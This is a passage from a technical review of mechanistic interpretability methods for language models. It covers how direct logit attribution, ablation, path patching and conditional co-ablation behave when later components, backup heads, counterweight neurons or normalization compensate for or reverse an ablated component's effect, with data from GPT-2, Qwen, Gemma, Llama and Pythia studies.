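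Agarwal, Tariq J. and Rajbhar (2026) studied the largest models in this group in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*. They examined long calculations in which a model writes a single wrong plus or minus sign, and applied direct logit attribution to the model's MLP layers. The table gives the average contribution of one layer to the logit of "+" relative to "−" in determinant calculations where the model wrote "+".

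| Model | Layer | "+" was wrong | "+" was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 75 | −0.72 | −1.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 58 | −0.98 | +2.30 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 79 | +2.99 | +3.38 |

Qwen's layer 75 pushes toward a minus sign even when the model correctly writes a plus. Layer 77 pushes the other way and usually preserves the correct answer. In the first task, Gemma's layer 58 opposes the plus sign only when the plus is wrong, but in a second task, integration by parts, it supports wrong plus signs by 0.66. Whether layer 58 counts as opposing the plus sign therefore depends on which calculations the researcher examines.

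Improvements after ablation are also easy to find in larger models. Nguyen and colleagues searched three 3-billion-parameter models for sets of up to three heads whose removal raises accuracy. They chose each set using one group of examples and tested it on another. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of model and task, by 1.3 to 13.1 percentage points. The largest gain was on arithmetic in SmolLM3, from 70.4 to 83.5 percent. Some of the smaller gains could be noise, such as a 1.6-point increase on 500 programming problems, which is a difference of eight problems.

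They used only zero ablation and did not examine what the heads compute, so the improvements don't establish that the heads suppress the behavior. *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports gains from removing a few heads in models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. It attributes the gains to competition between circuits, but states this only as a belief. These studies looked for opposing components, or for ablations that improve performance, on particular tasks, so they show that both occur in larger models but not what share of components oppose a typical behavior.

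### Where direct attribution misleads

Direct logit attribution assumes that whatever a component writes stays in the residual stream until the end. That is a reasonable approximation for the last few layers, but output from an early layer passes through many later components, which can use it, cancel it or reverse its effect.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a clear case in a four-layer model, described in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*. Six heads in the third layer erase about 90 percent of what one head in the first layer, 0.2, writes. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", head 0.2 appears to favor "bottom" over "top" when measured by direct logit attribution. But its attribution stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues fed it unrelated text, so it wasn't using the sentence to choose a word. Its output happened to point toward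 "bottom", and later heads were removing that output.

The erasing heads can look like suppressors. Suppose an early head adds 2 to the logit of "bottom" and later heads subtract 1.8 to remove its output. Attribution assigns the later heads −1.8, although the early and later heads together add 0.2 and the later heads aren't responding to a prediction. A researcher can tell erasure from suppression by checking whether the negative contribution tracks the model's prediction across prompts. Janiak and colleagues recommend testing prompts with different correct answers and also using activation patching, which includes indirect effects.

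Attribution and patching often pick out different components. Gema and colleagues ranked heads by how strongly they write the right answer when they read the relevant passage. Only two of the top ten heads in Qwen3-8B, and three of the top ten in Gemma-3-12B, also ranked in the top ten by patching. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) reports that direct attribution selected larger circuits than patching did in transformers that search for formulas to fit data. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) acknowledges that its own attribution method can miss suppressors altogether, such as the negative name movers.

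Even an accurate attribution in a late layer doesn't show how much the model's answer depends on that layer's output. Agarwal and colleagues found that late layers write the sign in all five models they studied closely. In Llama-3.3-70B, subtracting the sign direction from the residual stream corrected 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in integration problems. In Phi-4, the same intervention corrected almost none, because about 15 layers all wrote the sign and the typical margin was 17.8 logits. A suppressor in a model like that could have a clearly negative attribution, yet ablating it might not change any answers.

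## Testing whether later components caused the reversal

Ablating a head can strengthen an answer even when the head's output pushes toward that answer. This can happen because ablation also changes the inputs to later components, and their outputs may shift toward the answer by more than the head contributed.

### Direct, indirect and total effects

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect, the intact score minus the ablated score. It has two parts:

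**total effect = direct effect + indirect effect**

The direct effect is the change in the component's own contribution to the logits, with everything after it held fixed. The indirect effect is the change in what later components contribute, including any change in the final rescaling.

Suppose a head adds 1 to the logit difference, and one later component reads the head's output. Here are two networks in which zeroing the head raises the logit difference from +2 to +3:

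| Run | Head | Later component | Everything else | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A, intact | +1 | −2 | +3 | +2 |
| Network A, head zeroed | 0 | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| Network B, intact | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Network B, head zeroed | 0 | +2 | +1 | +3 |

In both networks, the direct effect is +1, the indirect effect is −2 and the total effect is −1. Someone who saw only the total effect would call the head a suppressor.

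In network A, the later component subtracts twice what the head adds, and zeroing the head removes both contributions. The head's net effect in the intact network is therefore to make the network favor the answer less. In network B, the later component adds nothing until the head's output is missing, and then adds twice as much as the head did. The head supports the answer in normal operation, and the increase after ablation comes from the later component's response to the missing output.

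A head's indirect effect, through later components, can also reverse a behavior. If the head's direct effect on the logit difference is +1 and its indirect effect is +2, ablating it takes the logit difference from +2 to −1, but only a third of that change is due to the direct effect.

### Freezing later components and patching single paths

To isolate the direct effect, a researcher saves the final scaling factor and the output of every later component in the intact run, then holds them at those values while ablating the head. In both example networks, the logit difference then falls from +2 to +1, and this drop is the head's direct support. The pattern-preserving ablation that Olsson and colleagues described does this only partially, because it freezes the later heads' attention patterns but not the values those heads read.

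Path patching isolates one indirect route. The researcher replaces the head's output only in the input to a chosen later component. In both networks, this raises the logit difference from +2 to +4, so the path has an effect of −2.

These tests show that a later component caused the reversal, but they give the same results for networks A and B. Measuring the later component's contribution in the intact run distinguishes the two, because it is −2 in A and 0 in B. Halving the head's output instead of removing it can also distinguish them. A's score rises to +2.5 if its later component responds in proportion, while B's score drops to +1.5 if its later component switches on only when the head falls below a quarter of its normal strength.

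Freezing also puts the network in a state it never normally reaches, because a frozen component keeps the output it had when the signal was present. If later components affect each other, the results of releasing them one at a time depend on the order and may not add up to the indirect effect. Measuring each later component's direct contribution in both runs is simpler. With the scaling factor fixed, the changes in these contributions add up exactly to the indirect effect, although they don't show which later component influenced which.

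### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Self-repair happens when later components change after an ablation and restore part of the lost effect. Wang and colleagues found an early example in the sentences about John and Mary. When they ablated the name movers, other heads began to contribute more to the right name, so they called these heads backup name movers.

In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the shift on their own prompts for the same task. The table gives the direct contribution of each group of heads to the logit difference. The small remainder comes from other parts of the model.

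| Source | Intact | Three name movers zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 |
| Logit difference of the whole model | +2.57 | +2.29 |

The name movers, the heads that do most to supply the right name, had a direct effect of 2.52 logits but a total effect of only 0.28. With about 0.3 logits more compensation, ablating these heads would have made the model favor the right name more.

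The eight documented backups provided only about half of the heads' compensation, and the other 133 heads, including the two negative name movers, provided the rest. Copy suppression predicts some of this, because a head that suppresses copied words has less to suppress once the copying heads are gone. McDougall and colleagues estimated that copy suppression accounts for 39 percent of self-repair in one narrow task, so even there most self-repair had other causes.

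Gong and colleagues also used freezing to check that the backups matter. When they zeroed the name movers and held the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model, the logit difference fell by 0.57 more than it did from zeroing the name movers alone. This extra drop is about half of the rise in the backups' direct contribution, possibly because other heads compensated for the frozen ones.

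### Self-repair on ordinary text

*The Hydra Effect* reported that, on prompts that ask for facts, ablating one whole attention layer caused another to compensate. The effect reached only a few later layers. Late MLP layers also acted as a counterbalance by lowering the logit of the most probable token. The compensation occurred even though the language models had not been trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for backups.

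Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair of single heads on general text. They studied GPT-2, Pythia and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters, using up to a million tokens for each. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on unrelated text, then recorded the change in the correct next token's logit. In terms of effects, their measure is

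**self-repair = direct effect − total effect**

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Most heads matter on few tokens, so the team averaged each head's self-repair over the 2 percent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every model they tested, many heads in later layers were self-repaired.

The repair was usually incomplete on average, but it varied greatly from token to token. On some tokens it was far larger than the head's direct effect, and the logit of the correct token rose after the ablation. Some heads in Pythia-410M showed no clear relation between their direct effect and the result of ablating them. Rushing and Nanda concluded from such results that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanistic explanation. A reversal found on a few hand-picked prompts is therefore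 weak evidence that a head opposes the answer in general. A reversal that persists when averaged over many ordinary inputs is harder to explain by noisy self-repair.

Self-repair can also partly hide a real suppressor. If a head directly subtracts 1 from a logit, and later components subtract an extra 0.7 when the head is ablated, the logit rises by only 0.3. That increase has the right sign but understates the head's direct effect.

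### How much comes from normalization?

Some of the repair requires no response from any later head or neuron. Ablating a head often shrinks the residual stream, and the final normalization then amplifies everything that remains. If S is the scaling factor before ablation and S′ the factor after it, Rushing and Nanda write the change in the correct token's logit as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

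The last term is the change in the head's own contribution. Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, of which the head supplies 0.3, and the replacement supplies nothing:

| S/S′ | Gain from amplification | Loss of the head's contribution | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.300 | −0.300 |
| 1.02 | +0.300 | −0.306 | −0.006 |
| 1.04 | +0.600 | −0.312 | +0.288 |

A 2 percent amplification almost completely hides the head's contribution, and a 4 percent amplification reverses the sign. A logit difference is less affected because it is usually smaller than a single logit. Amplifying a difference of +2 by 4 percent adds only 0.08.

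How often this happens depends on the replacement value. For one head in Pythia-160M, S/S′ was above 1 on 91 percent of its most important tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. In the same model, only normalization comes after the heads in the last layer. Zeroing one of these heads sometimes raised the correct token's logit even when the head was directly supporting that token, so normalization alone had reversed the effect.

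Normalization made up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged across many layers. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as rough because they had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100 percent to get a usable average. Setting negative shares to zero raises the average, while capping shares above 100 percent lowers it. They recommend freezing the normalization, patching single paths or avoiding zero ablation.

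### Neurons that erase earlier outputs

Later neurons can also counteract what an earlier head writes. If a head adds x to a logit and a neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, ablating the head also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3x. If the neuron subtracts 1.3x instead, ablating the head raises the logit by 0.3x.

Rushing and Nanda found that a few such neurons often did much of the repair. When they ablated one head in Llama-7B, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in the final MLP layer, made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in more than 40 percent of cases. Many of the other neurons also changed slightly, but their effects largely canceled each other.

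The neurons responsible differed between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda listed the ten neurons that repaired the most on each token. No neuron appeared on more than 16 percent of these lists. They suggest that different neurons erase different kinds of output.

They also offer a speculative reason to expect backups. An early component may write a signal that some task needs doing, and the first suitable head does the task and marks it as done. If an experimenter ablates that head, the signal remains and a later head can act on it. This arrangement would resemble network B.

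### Counterweights and the affine law

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They propose that later components always respond to an earlier component in a fixed proportion, and that ablation only exposes this response. They tested the idea in four language models on what they call the core, the neurons that carry the true/false verdict.

They set the core to different doses, where +1 is its normal activation and −1 its activation on the matched statement of the opposite class. At each dose, they measured how much a later neuron contributed to the correct verdict. To do this, they swapped that neuron's activation for its value on the matched statement, with the core set to the same dose there. The drop in the score is the neuron's contribution, which they describe with a straight line:

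$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The dose is λ, and "own" is the part of the contribution that doesn't depend on the core. The slope γ shows how the neuron responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call the neuron a counterweight if γ is negative, which means its contribution rises as the core's signal weakens, and a relay if γ is positive, which means it passes the core's signal on. A backup that switched on suddenly would produce a flat line followed by a jump.

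Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 directions (single neurons or comparable parts of heads and MLP layers), chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, such as "true" or "fake". Of these, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, with 52 counterweights and 16 relays. This ratio depends on how the directions were chosen, so it doesn't show how common counterweights are in general.

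These 68 directions all respond to the core, but a straight line describes some of them poorly. In the fits used for the count, two had an R² below 0.1, so the line explained less than a tenth of the variation.

For a better test of the lines, the team used two doses left out of the fitting, +½ and −½. The lines predicted the contributions at these doses with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model. Both doses lie between ones already used, so any smooth curve would do fairly well. Interpolating between neighboring measurements gave about a quarter of the lines' squared error. The results are good evidence that the response is gradual and weaker evidence that it is exactly linear.

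### A neuron that changes sides

One counterweight in Qwen2.5-7B went from strongly opposing the correct verdict to strongly supporting it. Each value in the table is the sum for a true statement and its false partner. The last column extends the line fitted between +1 and −1.

| Dose | Measured contribution | Contribution predicted by the line |
|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −5.7 | −5.9 |
| −1 | −1.0 | −1.3 |
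| −3 | +6.2 | +3.4 |
| −5 | +8.4 | +8.0 |
| −7 | +8.7 | +12.7 |

All the positive values come from doses below −1, where the core's activation is more extreme than on either statement. At the two natural values, +1 and −1, the neuron pushes against the correct verdict, though much less at −1. The move from −5.7 to +8.7 therefore shows that the neuron can support the correct verdict under an extreme intervention, but not that it acts as a backup on normal inputs.

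Some directions change sign within the natural range. A neuron in Gemma-2-9B went from −2.1 at the normal dose to +1.1 at a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues found a sign change for 53 of the 68 directions, 21 of them between doses of +1 and −1.

The "own" term matters for inversions. For the Qwen neuron, the line gives a contribution of −3.6 at a dose of 0, where the core no longer distinguishes true from false. Removing the core's signal would therefore weaken the neuron's opposition but leave more than half of it in place. If the rest of the network then provided too little support for the correct verdict, this pre-existing opposition could invert the answer.

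The name "counterweight" can mislead, because a component with a negative slope can still support the answer. If own is +2.5 and γ is −0.5, the component contributes +2 normally and +2.5 at a dose of 0. The backup name movers behave similarly, since they already supported the right name before Gong and colleagues removed the main name movers.

### Is self-repair one process or several?

The strongest evidence for a standing response is that the network's weights partly predict it. Ahmad and colleagues compared the vector the core writes with the weights each later direction uses to read the residual stream. Directions with a closer match tended to have larger slopes, whether positive or negative, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The match correlated about equally well with the directions' contributions in the intact model, so it isn't specific to the slope.

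They also tested heads in GPT-2 small on the task with two names, using two name movers as the core. Of the ten heads from the published circuit that come after the core, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. Head 10.7, the copy suppressor, had a slope of −0.89, seven times larger than the next. Head 11.10's response was curved but became nearly straight when the team controlled head 10.7 along with the core. An apparently irregular response can therefore come from another component in between.

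This account could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found. Their replacement values came from random text, so the dose would have varied randomly too. Even a response perfectly proportional to the dose would then vary from token to token.

It is harder to explain all of their results this way. The neurons that did most of the repair changed from prompt to prompt, while Ahmad and colleagues used one question format and measured only the answer token. Ordinary text also often has no matched input with the opposite answer, so it is not obvious how to define the dose.

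The two studies also differ on normalization, but their results are compatible. Ahmad and colleagues checked three later neurons and found that normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the change in them. They used swaps, which are less likely than deletions to shrink the residual stream.

The claim of a single mechanism therefore goes beyond the evidence, which comes mainly from one true-or-false task, plus ten heads in a small model. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that barely respond in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

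### Finding backups with conditional co-ablation

A backup that does nothing in the intact model looks exactly like an irrelevant component when a researcher ablates it alone. Gong and colleagues' method, conditional co-ablation, therefore measures each candidate twice. The researcher:

1. ablates each candidate in the intact model and measures how much the predictions change;
2. ablates the component or group whose backups are of interest;
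3. ablates each candidate again, with that group still missing;
4. ranks the candidates by how much their effect grew.

The measure of change covers the whole output distribution and gives more weight to tokens that are probable under the intact model. If ablating a head changes the predictions by 0.1 when the main group is present and by 0.6 when it is missing, the head's score is 0.5. A head whose ablation changes the predictions by 0.9 in both cases scores 0.

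The team tested this on the eight documented backup name movers. Each score below is the chance that the method ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Replacement value | Ranking by ordinary ablation | Ranking by growth |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.603 | 0.941 |
| Mean | 0.753 | 0.974 |
| Resampled activation | 0.691 | 0.961 |
| Random values with the normal mean and spread | 0.699 | 0.963 |

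The ranking barely depends on the replacement value. However, the experimenters drew each head's resampled or random activation once and kept it fixed, so all four methods inserted a constant. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

The result depends on removing the right heads. When Gong and colleagues removed similarly damaging sets of three other heads at a similar depth, the score fell to about 0.40. But only four of the top eight heads in the main ranking were documented backups. In tests on other mechanisms, growth was positively related to how much repair a head carried in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.123.

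One of their experiments also bears on whether backups switch on suddenly. The team reduced the name movers' outputs in four equal steps and measured how much additional damage it did to ablate a backup:

| Reduction in the name movers' outputs | Average effect of ablating one backup |
|---|---|
| None | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The effect starts above zero and grows by almost the same amount each time, as we would expect from a response that is always present and proportional. Averaging over eight heads and many prompts could still hide sudden changes that happen at different points.

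A researcher applying the method to a reversal has to look at both ends of the ranking. In network B, the later component affects the answer only after the head is ablated, so its score is positive and it ranks near the top. The later component in network A opposes the answer until the head is ablated and then does nothing, so its score is negative and it ranks near the bottom. The score doesn't measure whether a component helps or hurts the answer, so the researcher still has to test that separately.

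### What each account implies for a reversed total effect

Suppose a component directly supports an answer, but ablating it makes the answer stronger. The interpretation depends on which change in later components outweighed the loss of that direct support.

| Later response | Evidence for it | Meaning of the reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Normalization amplifies the other contributions | The increase disappears when the scaling factor stays at its intact value | The component's output supports the answer, and there is no sign that it triggers opposition |
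| A neuron or head stops opposing the component's signal | It already opposes the answer in the intact run, and the score rises from the first small step | The component supports the answer directly, but its net effect in the intact model is negative |
| A backup adds more than the component did | It contributes little in the intact run and more after the ablation | The component normally helps, and the increase describes the network without it |
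| The replacement value disturbs a later component | The indirect effect changes sign with other replacement values, or appears only far from normal activations | The increase is not evidence about the component's normal role |

More than one of these changes can happen at once. In GPT-2 small, backup heads and weaker suppression both contributed. A researcher can freeze each group of components separately and check whether the total effect becomes positive again.

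The parenthesis classifiers would be convenient for this test because they have at most three layers. Li and colleagues' single-head ablations raised the nesting score in models with sign-matching heads, but later layers could change their outputs in response. Repeating the ablation with those layers fixed at their outputs from the intact model would show whether the head's own output pushes toward True. If the logit for False no longer rises relative to True, the increase came from the later layers.
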